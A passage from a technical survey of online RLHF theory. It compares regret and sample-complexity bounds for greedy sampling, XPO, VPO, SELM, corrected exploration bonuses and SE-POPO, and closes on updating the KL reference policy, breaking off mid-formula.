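Theorem 2 of Xiong and colleagues makes this precise. Let v be the average of φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_0) over prompts. With T of order d batches, up to logarithms, and with probability at least 1 − 3δ, there is a round t_0 in which

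J(π*) − J(π_(t_0)) ≤ √(d/(γ²m)) + ρ · ‖v‖_(Σ⁻¹) − β · E[KL(π*‖π_(t_0))],

up to constants and logarithms. Here Σ adds up all offline comparisons and all batches so far, without dividing by m, and ρ is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ. Since v is a single vector, the offline data need to measure only one direction well.

The coverage assumption puts a number on "well". It requires

(mT)^(1−α) · ‖v‖_(Σ_off⁻¹) ≤ C_cov

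for some exponent α between 0 and 1, where Σ_off contains the offline comparisons alone. The second term of the bound is then at most ρ · C_cov · (mT)^(α−1). (The published version of this second bound has d² in place of d in the first term, which the derivation does not need.)

The exponent α depends on the relative sizes of the offline and new datasets. If the offline comparisons add information about v at a steady rate, ‖v‖_(Σ_off⁻¹) falls like 1/√n_off, and the assumption holds with α = 1 − log(n_off)/(2 log(mT)). Datasets of equal size give α = 1/2. Llama 2's 1.5 million offline and 1.4 million new comparisons give α = 0.498. With 10,000 offline comparisons and a million new ones, α rises to 2/3, and the factor (mT)^(α−1) is 0.01, compared with 0.001 if there were also a million offline comparisons.

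The constant C_cov depends on how often the features that matter vary in the offline data. Suppose accuracy is worth a reward of 1, β = 0.1, and both offline responses come from π_0. If π_0 gives the accurate response 5% of the time, C_cov is about 3.1. If it gives the accurate response once in 10,000 times, C_cov is about 49, and shrinking the second term to the same size takes about 250 times as many comparisons.

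Xiong and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic offline method has a gap of at most 2ρ · ‖v‖_(Σ_off⁻¹). The hybrid bound contains the same kind of term plus another one, so it is no better than the offline bound if we consider only the offline data's coverage. New comparisons may therefore seem unnecessary when the offline data already cover v.

Fresh data helps through the matrix Σ, which does not appear in the second form of the theorem. As π̂ approaches π*, each new pair compares a response from a policy close to π* with one from π_0, so the new data covers the direction v. In the 5% example, 95% of such pairs differ in accuracy, against 9.5% of offline pairs. In the 1-in-10,000 example, a thousand new pairs contain as many informative comparisons as 3.4 million offline ones. Xiong and colleagues expect this improvement in typical problems but do not prove a rate for it.

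### The KL penalty as a source of coverage

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* keeps the pairing with π_0 but drops the offline dataset. After each comparison, the learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward. It then draws one response from that policy and one from π_0 for the next comparison. The method is greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty, but the responses are still random.

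The proof rests on a property of Gibbs policies. For rewards between 0 and 1, exp(r(x,a)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does its average Z(x). Their ratio therefore satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π_r(a|x)/π_0(a|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

for every response and every candidate reward. Without a KL penalty, the best policy may be deterministic, and no such limit exists.

The limit also explains why the offline dataset is no longer needed. For comparisons drawn from π_0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C_cov² ≤ (e^(1/β) − 1)/2, so the coverage assumption of Xiong and colleagues holds automatically. The resulting bound on C_cov is below 1 at β = 1 but about 105 at β = 0.1.

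The lower limit keeps a wrong estimate from removing a good response. Suppose π_0 gives the accurate response 5% of the time, and the learner wrongly estimates a reward of 0 for it and 1 for the inaccurate response. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy still gives the accurate response 1.9% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so only about once in 420,000 responses, so almost all the exploration comes from draws from π_0, which still include the accurate response 5% of the time.

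This can be turned into a bound on the loss. Let Δ(x,a) be the error of the estimated reward. By the quadratic route, the loss is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of Δ under the Gibbs policies between π* and π̂. Each of these policies gives any response at most e^(1/β) times its probability under π_0, so the variance of Δ under it is at most e^(1/β) times the variance under π_0. For independent responses a from π̂ and a′ from π_0, the average of (Δ(x,a) − Δ(x,a′))² is at least the variance under π_0. Together these give

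J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (e^(1/β)/(2β)) · E[(Δ(x,a) − Δ(x,a′))²].

The right side contains the squared error on the same kind of pair that the learner collects, so the learner can control the loss with this data without searching for uncertain responses.

### Logarithmic regret

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T comparisons is of order

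e^(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ).

N is again the covering number of the reward class, or its size if the class is finite. The eluder dimension d_E is the sum of the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, along the worst possible sequence of pairs. For linear rewards, the potential lemma bounds it by about 2d log(1 + T/d). If T grows from a thousand to a million, log T doubles, while the √T in the regret bound of Xiong and colleagues grows about 32-fold.

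The theorem statement focuses on T and is imprecise about β. The proof in the appendix ends with the factor 4e^(2/β+1)/β because it moves the error from an intermediate policy to the sampling policy in two steps, each of which contributes a factor of e^(1/β). The inequality above needs only one such step and gives e^(1/β)/β. The proof also uses a factor of 2e to convert squared errors in probabilities into squared errors in rewards, but the correct factor is 4e².

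The same paper proves that greedy learning from a fixed dataset drawn from π_0 reaches a gap of ε after about e^(2/β)/(βε) comparisons, up to a logarithm. This bound has the same dependence on ε and the same exponential factor as the online bound, so the result does not show that online data are better than offline data. The limit on the probability ratio makes π_0 cover everything to some degree, and the online proof uses only that coverage. Kim and colleagues do find an advantage for online data, because their theory of on-policy coverage accounts for how coverage improves as the policy improves.

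The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* use five-dimensional prompts, six fixed responses and a reward with 25 unknown parameters. At β = 1, greedy sampling and two optimistic variants with bonus weights of 0.3 and 0.5 converged at similar speeds, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret in later rounds. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3. These tests are easy in one respect, because π_0 only has to sample a good response from among six. As described, the rewards average about 3, outside the theorem's assumed range of 0 to 1.

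### Removing the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension can be very large for rich classes of rewards. In September 2026, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* removed it from the bound for the same algorithm. The new proof compares the current policy with all past policies at once.

The fit in round t has a small total error on past data. With high probability, its expected squared errors on reward differences, added up over the pairs of policies used in rounds 1 to t − 1, come to at most 24e² · log(2NT³/δ). All these policies are Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1, so any two of them give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β). The error under the policy that matters now is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average past error, which shrinks like 1/(t − 1). Adding up 1/(t − 1) over T rounds gives about log T, and the regret is of order

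(e^(2/β)/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

No measure of surprise appears, because the past policies already give every response at least a small probability. The paper proves the theorem first for numeric ratings of single responses and then for comparisons. Both results have the factor e^(2/β)/β and differ only in the constant, which is 72 for ratings and 24e², or about 177, for comparisons. For general preferences, which need not come from a reward, the factor is e^(3/β)/β.

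For comparisons with π_0, the inequality derived earlier improves the factor here too. The past error in each round is at least the variance of Δ under π_0, whichever policy supplied the first response, so the loss in round t is at most

12e² · (e^(1/β)/β) · log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

This is about 5 times smaller than the published bound at β = 1 and 44,000 times smaller at β = 0.1. The improvement does not apply to ratings of single responses, because the data then contain no draws from π_0. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves a related bound for general preferences that has a single factor of e^(1/β) but still contains the eluder dimension.

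With linear rewards, the bound still grows with the dimension d because log N does. The older bound multiplies log N by the eluder dimension and so grows like d², which makes the new bound smaller by about a factor of d.

The new proof also bounds the gap in every round simultaneously, including the last, while the theorem of Xiong and colleagues guarantees only that at least one round is good. But the published constants are far too large for planning. Even with only five candidate rewards, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 for the last policy only after about 7 million comparisons.

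### Where optimism has the better bound

Zhao and colleagues' optimistic algorithm for numeric ratings adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, large enough that the sum is at least the true reward with high probability. It then samples from the Gibbs policy of this raised estimate. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* reports that the algorithm's regret is of order (d_E/β) · log(NT/δ), with no exponential factor.

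Optimism avoids that factor because it makes every error an overestimate. Let Δ ≥ 0 be the amount by which the raised estimate exceeds the true reward, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy of r* + sΔ for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1. The average of Δ² under π_s changes with s at the rate (1/β) · Cov(Δ, Δ²), which cannot be negative when Δ ≥ 0. The average is therefore largest at s = 1, under the policy that the learner samples from. A greedy learner can underestimate a good response. Its policy then hardly ever gives that response, so the error may be much larger under π* than in new data.

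For comparisons, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* gets the same bound without changing the main policy. It draws the first response from the greedy policy, then selects the response whose reward difference from the first is most uncertain. By Hoeffding's lemma, the loss is at most 1/(8β) times the squared range of Δ over all responses. Whatever the first response is, some other response differs from it in Δ by at least half that range. The learner does not know which one, but the uncertainty of the selected pair bounds the error for every response paired with the first.

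This rule resembles the enhancer, but it chooses a single response instead of a policy and doesn't limit the KL divergence. The analysis uses the quadratic route, which gives logarithmic regret. As with the enhancer, the chosen response is hard to produce in practice.

The table gives the β-dependent factors in the three bounds. The first two multiply log T, and the last multiplies the eluder dimension.

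| β | Greedy, published: e^(2/β)/β | Greedy against π_0, improved: e^(1/β)/β | Optimistic or most uncertain: 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 | 742 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 220,000 | 10 |

Greedy sampling has a smaller published bound than optimism when e^(2/β) · log T is below the eluder dimension. With ten features and a million comparisons, the eluder dimension is at most about 230 and log T is about 14. If we ignore constants, greedy sampling then has the smaller bound for β above 0.71, or above 0.36 with the improved factor. With 4,096 features, these thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.12. At β = 0.1, which Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, optimism has the smaller bound in all four cases.

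Regularisation can be even weaker in practice. The KL divergence of a policy from π_0 is an average of log(π/π_0), so for rewards between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed 1/β. Xiong and colleagues quote a divergence of more than 25, which would require β below 0.04, where e^(1/β) is above 70 billion. The bounds for greedy sampling therefore do not explain any success it has in such runs.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* also proves that the optimistic method's regret is at most of order √(d_E · T), up to logarithms, for every β. This bound is smaller than the d_E/β bound when β is below √(d_E/T), which is about 0.015 in the ten-feature example. The KL penalty is then too weak to improve on the usual √T rate for bandit problems.

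All of these are upper bounds, so a larger bound does not prove that an algorithm does worse. In the paper's experiment, which algorithm had lower regret depended on β. The experiment used numeric ratings with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, and ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds. For large and moderate β, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than the optimistic algorithm. As β fell towards 0.0005, greedy sampling sometimes stayed with a poor response, and the optimistic algorithm had lower regret. The greedy learner never drew responses from π_0, although doing so would have kept the other responses in the data.

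The exponential comes from the KL penalty, not from greedy sampling. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study a wider family of penalties, including the χ² penalty, which is β/2 times the average of (π/π_0 − 1)² under π_0. Its optimal policy gives response a the probability π_0(a|x) · max(0, 1 + (r(x,a) − c(x))/β), where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, this policy raises a response's probability by at most a factor of 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1, compared with 22,026 under the KL penalty. But it can also give a response zero probability, so a greedy learner would depend on the draws from π_0 to find that response again.

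### Choosing only the top-ranked response

Kang also studies the loss from always giving the top-ranked response in online learning. The sum of this loss over rounds is called temperature-zero regret. To collect data, the learner still draws both responses in each pair from the randomised Gibbs policy. Kang proves that the expected regret stays below a constant, however long the learner continues.

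As in Kang's offline result, the margin must be uniform, meaning that the best response leads by at least a fixed amount for every reward in the class. Two rewards that differ by less than half the margin everywhere then rank the same responses first. Since the class is compact, finitely many groups of rewards this close together cover it, so the responses a reward ranks first are either the best ones or worse by at least some fixed amount. Rewards that rank worse responses first also predict people's choices less well, again by at least a fixed amount. The probability that maximum likelihood selects one of these rewards after t comparisons falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these probabilities over t is finite.

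Logarithmic regret and bounded regret are compatible because they measure different losses. For example, if two responses have a true reward difference of 1, β = 1, and every comparison pairs the two, then the estimated difference has a variance of about 1/(0.197t) after t comparisons. By the quadratic formula, the expected regularised loss is about 1/(2t) per round, which adds up to about half of log T over T rounds. After 100 comparisons, the regularised loss is still about 0.005 per round, but the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign is about 5 in a million.

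Always giving the top-ranked response can score lower on the regularised objective than the unchanged model does, as in the first section's two-response example at β = 1. Kang's measure suits a different use, in which developers keep the reward model and use it to choose among outputs. Even then, a language model has too many possible responses to rank them all, so developers use the best of a sample in place of the best overall.

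For linear rewards, the uniform margin is a very restrictive condition. It fails for the usual class, which contains θ = 0, where all responses tie. Removing a small region around zero does not help, because any continuous path between two values of θ with different top-ranked responses passes through a tie. A connected class can therefore satisfy the margin only if all its rewards already agree on the best responses, so there is nothing left to learn about which are best. The theorem is nontrivial only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of candidates.

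Assuming a margin only in the true reward would be more natural. The error bound for logistic regression then gives a similar conclusion, provided that the data cover all relevant directions at a steady rate. The estimated reward can rank the wrong response first only if its error is at least as large as the margin, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

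Kang's simulations come closer to this second situation. They use the same kind of linear problem as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, and Kang notes that the fitted class includes the zero reward. Kang generated random problems until the best response to each of the 20,000 prompts led by at least 0.2. The 47th problem was accepted, so a uniform margin was rare even with six responses. In 50 runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100, and the total loss then levelled off. With offline data from π_0, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale).

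The constant bound on the regret can also be enormous. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1 after subtracting their average under π_0, Kang's formula contains the factor e^(8/β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 6 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. As in the other greedy results, the exponential accounts for the possibility that a policy almost never produces the responses that must be compared. Here, the method draws no responses from π_0 that would reduce this factor.

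### From single comparisons to large batches

Of these results, only Theorem 2 of Xiong and colleagues covers large batches. The algorithms in the two papers on greedy sampling and in Kang's paper refit after every observation, as does the optimistic algorithm. Developers who collect thousands of labels between refits need to check what happens when the policy lags behind the data.

The proof without the eluder dimension survives this change almost intact. Its bound on past errors holds for any sequence of sampling policies, including one that stays fixed for m comparisons. Write the guarantee after n comparisons as a gap of at most A/n, where A contains the factors in β and the logarithms. The policy in batch k comes from a fit to (k − 1)m comparisons, so the whole batch adds at most A/(k − 1) to the regret. The first batch has no data behind it and adds m times the gap of π_0. After T batches,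 the regret is at most

m · (J(π*) − J(π_0)) + A · (1 + log T),

and the final policy has a gap of at most A/(mT), however the developers divide the comparisons. Even a single batch is enough, as the offline theorem for data from π_0 already implied.

Proofs that use the eluder dimension need more care because they count each pair's uncertainty given all earlier data, and that uncertainty is out of date within a batch. In the worst case, each new direction uses up a full batch, which adds a term of order m · d_E to the regret. For linear rewards, refitting whenever the determinant of Σ has doubled avoids this. Kang's bound also grows by an amount proportional to m, since a wrong top choice stays in use until the next refit.

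Whatever the batch size, the learner must fix both policies before it sees the batch's labels, draw the two responses independently, and refit to all the data. The estimated rewards must also stay within the assumed range, because the limit on the probability ratio depends on that range. Neither PPO nor DPO enforces this limit on a neural network. Training can push the probability of a response far below e^(−1/β) times its original value, and the response will then appear in new data only if the second policy is still π_0.

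## Exploration bonuses inside the training loss

Developers can add a term to the policy's training loss instead of searching for an enhancer. The term favours rewards under which the model could improve a lot on π_0, which makes the fitted policy optimistic. When the data leave a response's reward uncertain, the policy generates the response as if its reward were high, and people's choices then confirm or correct that assumption. Three groups posted versions of this idea in the same week of May 2024.

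### A policy that contains its own reward estimate

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, gave the version with the most general theory, known as XPO. It starts from DPO, which treats β log(π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) as the reward implied by a policy and fits differences in implied reward to people's choices. For the optimal policy, the Gibbs formula gives

β log(π*(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) = r*(x,a) − V*(x),

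where V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest value of the regularised objective at prompt x. Averaging over the responses of π_0 gives

V*(x) − E_(π_0)[r*(x,a)] = −β · E_(π_0)[log(π*(a|x)/π_0(a|x))].

The left side is the improvement of the optimal policy over the unchanged model, and the right side contains only log-probabilities. The same identity holds for any candidate policy and its implied reward, so a candidate that gives π_0's responses lower log-probability implies a larger improvement.

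In each round, XPO draws a response a from the current policy and a response ã from π_0, and a person compares them. The next policy minimises

α · Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i) − Σ_i log σ(r̂(x_i,a_i⁺) − r̂(x_i,a_i⁻)),

where r̂ is the implied reward of π, a⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ the other one. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, and α sets the strength of the bonus.

Suppose that π_0 gives the accurate response once in 10,000 times, β = 0.1, and the reward for accuracy could be anything from −1 to 1. The first pair almost certainly contains two inaccurate responses, so the DPO loss is the same for every candidate reward. The bonus therefore selects 1, and the Gibbs policy for that reward gives the accurate response 69% of the time. The second pair is then likely to be informative.

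### The guarantee for XPO

The proof splits the suboptimality gap of a policy π into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_(π_0)[log π − log π*] + E[(r̂(x,a) − r̂(x,ã)) − (r*(x,a) − r*(x,ã))],

with a drawn from π and ã from π_0. The first part is the improvement that π* achieves minus the improvement that π promises, so it is negative when π is optimistic. The second part is the reward error on exactly the kind of pair that XPO collects. Since π* is itself a candidate, the minimiser cannot have a higher loss than π*, and this limits both parts together.

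With probability at least 1 − δ, the best of the T + 1 policies has a gap of at most order

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Here R is the range of the rewards, V bounds the size of the implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. As in Xiong and colleagues' theorem, developers need validation data to find the best policy.

The coverability C_cov measures how well a single distribution μ can cover all the candidate policies. For each μ, there is a largest ratio between the probability that any candidate policy gives a response and the probability that μ gives it, and C_cov is this ratio for the μ that makes it smallest. C_cov does not depend on π_0, and the learner does not need to know the best μ. With two possible responses, the ratio is at most 2 for a uniform μ, so C_cov is at most 2 however uneven π_0 is. With π_0 in place of μ, the ratio can reach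 e^(V/β).

Xie and colleagues also prove that sampling without a bonus can fail. They study online DPO, which draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, on a problem with only two possible responses. For small β, there is a π_0 for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. This is a lower bound, whereas the exponential factors in the previous section came from upper bounds. They note that it also applies to iterative and offline DPO.

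Exploration depends on which policies generate the two responses as well as on the bonus. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration at small β even when π_0 has good coverage. Their theorem allows the second response to come from any fixed policy or from a randomly chosen past policy. They add that the guarantee still holds with fewer rounds and larger batches.

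### XPO with linear rewards

For linear rewards, each candidate is the Gibbs policy π_θ of a reward ⟨θ, φ⟩. XPO then chooses θ by minimising the logistic loss minus

(α/β) · Σ_i [β log Z_θ(x_i) − ⟨θ, φ(x_i,ã_i)⟩].

On average, the bracket equals the predicted improvement over π_0 under θ. The learner therefore fits θ by maximum likelihood while favoring parameters that predict a larger improvement. In the theorem, α/β shrinks like 1/√T, so this preference weakens as the planned number of comparisons grows.

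A more general form of the theorem replaces C_cov with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which sums over rounds the squared error on new pairs divided by the total squared error on past pairs. For linear rewards, the potential lemma bounds this coefficient by order d log T. The logarithm of the number of candidates is also about d, and V and R are at most B. Ignoring logarithms, the gap is then of order B · e^(2B) · d/√T, which falls below ε after about B² · e^(4B) · d²/ε² comparisons.

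This bound matches the enhancer's d²/ε² and also has no factor of e^(1/β). Its dependence on the reward range is worse, because the enhancer's 1/γ² grows only like e^(2B). XPO does not have to search for an enhancer, but it has to minimise a loss that can have several local minima, because −log Z_θ is concave. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β falls. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the global minimum.

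### The terms in VPO and SELM

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward model instead of the policy. It adds the best achievable value, max_π J(π) under the candidate reward, as a bonus to the likelihood. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so VPO requires the average reward under a chosen calibration policy π_cal to be zero. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM, 2024) scores a candidate reward by how much the best policy's reward exceeds that of a response from π_0, minus the KL penalty.

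| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Guarantee for linear rewards |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | α · Σ log π(ã_i), with ã_i from π_0 | gap of order B · e^(2B) · d/√T |
| VPO | αβ · E[log(π/π_0)] under π_cal | regret of order e^(B + B/(2β)) · √(κdT) |
| SELM | a multiple of E[log π] under π_0 | none |

If π_cal = π_0, the three terms are the same in expectation, up to constants and the choice of α. The guarantees differ because VPO draws both responses from the current policy. VPO's bound contains the square root of κ · e^(B/β), where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_0. The current policy can make a response up to e^(B/β) times rarer than π_0 does, so a response can be up to κ · e^(B/β) times rarer in the data than under π_cal. XPO avoids this mismatch by drawing its second response from the same policy that the bonus uses.

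At B = 1 and β = 0.1, VPO's exponential factor is about 400, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that factor, about 163,000. The counterpart in XPO's bound is 4e⁴, about 220, for every β. Cen and colleagues also show that collecting M comparisons per round divides the regret by √M, so the average gap depends only on the total number of comparisons.

The simulations used either 10 responses or 50 responses with ten-dimensional features, and each round had five comparisons. With a well-chosen α, VPO had slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood alone in the first 100 rounds, but lower regret in the long run.

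### When the bonus cancels itself

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that this kind of bonus does not produce optimism. Its target is the bonus max_π J(π) without a calibration policy. That maximum equals β log Z(x), averaged over prompts. When the learner writes the reward as β log(π/π_0), as DPO does, the bonus becomes

β log Σ_a π_0(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) = β log 1 = 0.

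The bonus is zero for every policy, so the learner ends up with plain DPO.

When other penalties replace the KL divergence, the bonus pulls the policy back towards π_0 instead of vanishing. In the next table, π_0 gives the accurate response 5% of the time. Each column shows the bonus for four candidate policies, without constant factors. The bonus favors policies with larger values. "Forward KL" is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, and the Hellinger distance is another measure of the difference between two distributions.

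| Accurate responses under π | Uncalibrated, KL | Uncalibrated, Hellinger | Uncalibrated, forward KL | XPO and SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.99 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5% (same as π_0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.85 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.44 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

In the Hellinger and forward KL columns, the unchanged reference policy scores best, which discourages exploration. Under the KL penalty, the uncalibrated bonus does not favor any policy over another.

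The last column shows why the objection does not apply to XPO's theorem. XPO measures improvement relative to π_0, so its bonus is KL(π_0‖π), which is zero at π_0 and grows as the policy moves away, fastest when it moves towards responses that π_0 rarely gives. The objection does not apply to VPO's theorem either, because that theorem assumes calibrated rewards. According to an appendix to the critical paper, the implemented losses of all three methods do work. The remaining objection to XPO is that its derivation needs the logarithm in the KL penalty and so does not extend to other penalties. The objection to VPO is that its implementation replaces samples from π_cal with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero.

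### The proposed correction and its results

The corrected bonus is the average under π_0 of a function that falls as π(a|x) rises. Under the KL penalty, one version is −E_(π_0)[π(a|x)] and another is E_(π_0)[1/π(a|x)]. The formal condition requires a stronger push towards responses that past policies produced less often. Since developers cannot compute that history, the paper substitutes π_0. The condition therefore measures how rare a response is under π_0, not how uncertain its reward is, so a response that people have already compared thousands of times can still count as unexplored. XPO's term also satisfies the condition, and the paper lists it as a special case.

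The experiments trained two language models for three rounds, with preferences supplied by a reward model. The paper applied the corrected bonuses only to rejected responses, so that the bonuses would not lower the probability of preferred responses. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, under the KL penalty.

| Loss | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
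| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Uncalibrated bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Three corrected bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The uncalibrated bonus gave the same results as DPO, as expected from the algebra. Under the Hellinger penalty, it did worse than DPO on both models, by 1.2 and 2.9 percentage points. Under forward KL, it did 3.6 points worse than DPO on Mistral but 0.6 points better on Llama.

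XPO, VPO and SELM each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. XPO and SELM have the same expected bonus, yet which one scores higher depends on the model, so differences of one or two points may come from noise or tuning. The corrected bonuses beat DPO on both models by small margins, and a standard measure of response variety hardly changed.

A test on mathematics gave clearer evidence. The training set was about 12,000 problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. After training, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the corrected bonuses. Theory predicts that exploration helps most when correct answers are rare under π_0, as they are for these training problems.

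### Comparisons that hide large differences in reward

All the bounds so far grow exponentially with the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces this growth to comparisons between a good response and a much worse one. Suppose the best response has reward 6, a good one has reward 5, and π_0 gives responses with reward 0. The best and the good response both beat π_0's responses almost every time. Against another response with reward 5, they win 73% and 50% of the time, so telling them apart takes about 60 times as many labels with π_0's responses as with this one.

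A second response from π_0 therefore becomes less useful as the main policy improves. The algorithm in the paper, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. Start with π_0 as the opponent.
2. For T rounds, compare the current policy's responses with the opponent's, and refit the policy after each comparison. The bonus in the loss is the estimated probability of beating the opponent, not the estimated reward.
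3. Make a random mixture of the policies from these rounds the new opponent, and repeat for about R intervals, where R is the reward range.

The policy can make some progress even against a weak opponent. If the best response almost always beats the opponent, the new policy must almost always beat it too, and a win rate above 73.1% requires a reward advantage of more than 1. After about R intervals, the opponent is usually within 1 of the best response. From then on, the loss in reward is at most 20R times the loss in win probability, so converting between the two no longer introduces an exponential factor.

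The resulting bound is about d · R⁷ · log N/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of candidate rewards. It improves on the older bounds, which have a factor of 1/γ², only when the reward range R is large. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and 1/γ² is about 22,600, while at R = 10 they are about 10 million and 485 million. The paper swaps α with an auxiliary constant, so the published value of α is the inverse of what the proof needs, but correcting this leaves the bound unchanged.

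The theorem assumes that the *probability* of a preference is linear in d features of the pair. With linear rewards, the probability is the sigmoid of a linear function, so the theorem does not apply. An appendix replaces d with a general measure of complexity, but for linear rewards, the standard way to bound that measure compares the largest and smallest slopes of the sigmoid, which brings back a factor of order 1/γ². This result therefore does not settle whether an algorithm can avoid the exponential for linear rewards. The theorem also bounds the gap in reward without the KL penalty, and it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T.

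One experiment in the paper does test the explanation directly. With ordinary iterative DPO, drawing both responses from the latest policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model after three rounds, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the starting model. The average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63 respectively, so training with responses from the weaker starting model had taught the policy to beat that model but not to keep improving. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, contrary to its text and main results.)

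The evidence for the full algorithm is weaker. After three rounds, SE-POPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. The implementation also drew both responses from the latest policy and updated the reference policy every round, so it did not follow the schedule in the theorem.

### A confidence set in place of a bonus

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) keeps an enhancer for exploration but makes the main policy cautious. After each comparison, the learner forms a confidence set of the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the previous policy across that set.

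Keeping the previous policy always gives an advantage of zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is never negative. As long as the confidence set contains the true reward, no update makes the policy worse, so the last policy is at least as good as every earlier one.

Jia's guarantee covers linear rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons but leaves out the KL penalty. The regret over K comparisons is at most of order d√K/γ, up to logarithms and a factor of B, and Jia proves that no algorithm can do better than order d√K. The bounds match in d and K, but the upper bound has an extra factor of 1/γ, which is exponential in the reward range.

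## Keeping or updating the reference policy

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the KL penalty uses the starting model π_0 for the whole run. Many developers instead replace π_0 with a newer model between rounds. If they leave β unchanged, the policies keep moving towards pure reward maximisation instead of settling at π*. The KL weights used in the rounds determine how far they move.

### Three roles for a policy

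A model can have three roles in a round of iterative RLHF: the starting policy, whose weights initialize training; a sampling policy, which generates the responses that people compare; and the reference policy in the KL penalty. One checkpoint often fills all three roles, which makes it easy to attribute the effect of one role to another.

An exact policy-improvement oracle returns the same Gibbs policy from any starting policy. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, so its result depends on the starting policy. The sampling policies determine which reward differences the data measure, but under the Bradley–Terry model they do not affect the true reward, so they do not change the optimal policy. Only the reference policy appears in the objective J, and changing it changes the optimum.

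In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues started every round from the initial model and also used it as the reference, while newer models generated the responses. The reference can also be a model with no other role. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) fine-tuned one language model using a stronger one as the reference. This helped only when the two models were similar.

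### Where repeated updates lead

Suppose the learner knows the true reward r and uses each round's policy as the next round's reference. The Gibbs formula gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β), then π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β), and after t rounds

π_t(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(t · r(x,a)/β).

This is the Gibbs policy for the original reference with KL weight β/t. Each round applies the full penalty, but it only limits the distance from the previous policy.

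The table shows this for the example with two responses, rewards 1 and 0, a uniform π_0 and β = 1. The last column gives each policy's score on the original objective, with π_0 as the reference.

| Rounds | Effective KL weight | Better response | Original objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.953 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.340 |

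The first round maximizes J, and every later round lowers it. After three rounds, the policy has a lower J than the unchanged model, even though its expected reward rose in every round.

If expected reward is the real goal, the drift is an advantage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a rate for it. Let C be the average over prompts of 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability that π_0 gives one of the best responses to prompt x. With exact updates, the expected reward after t rounds is within

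β · log C / t

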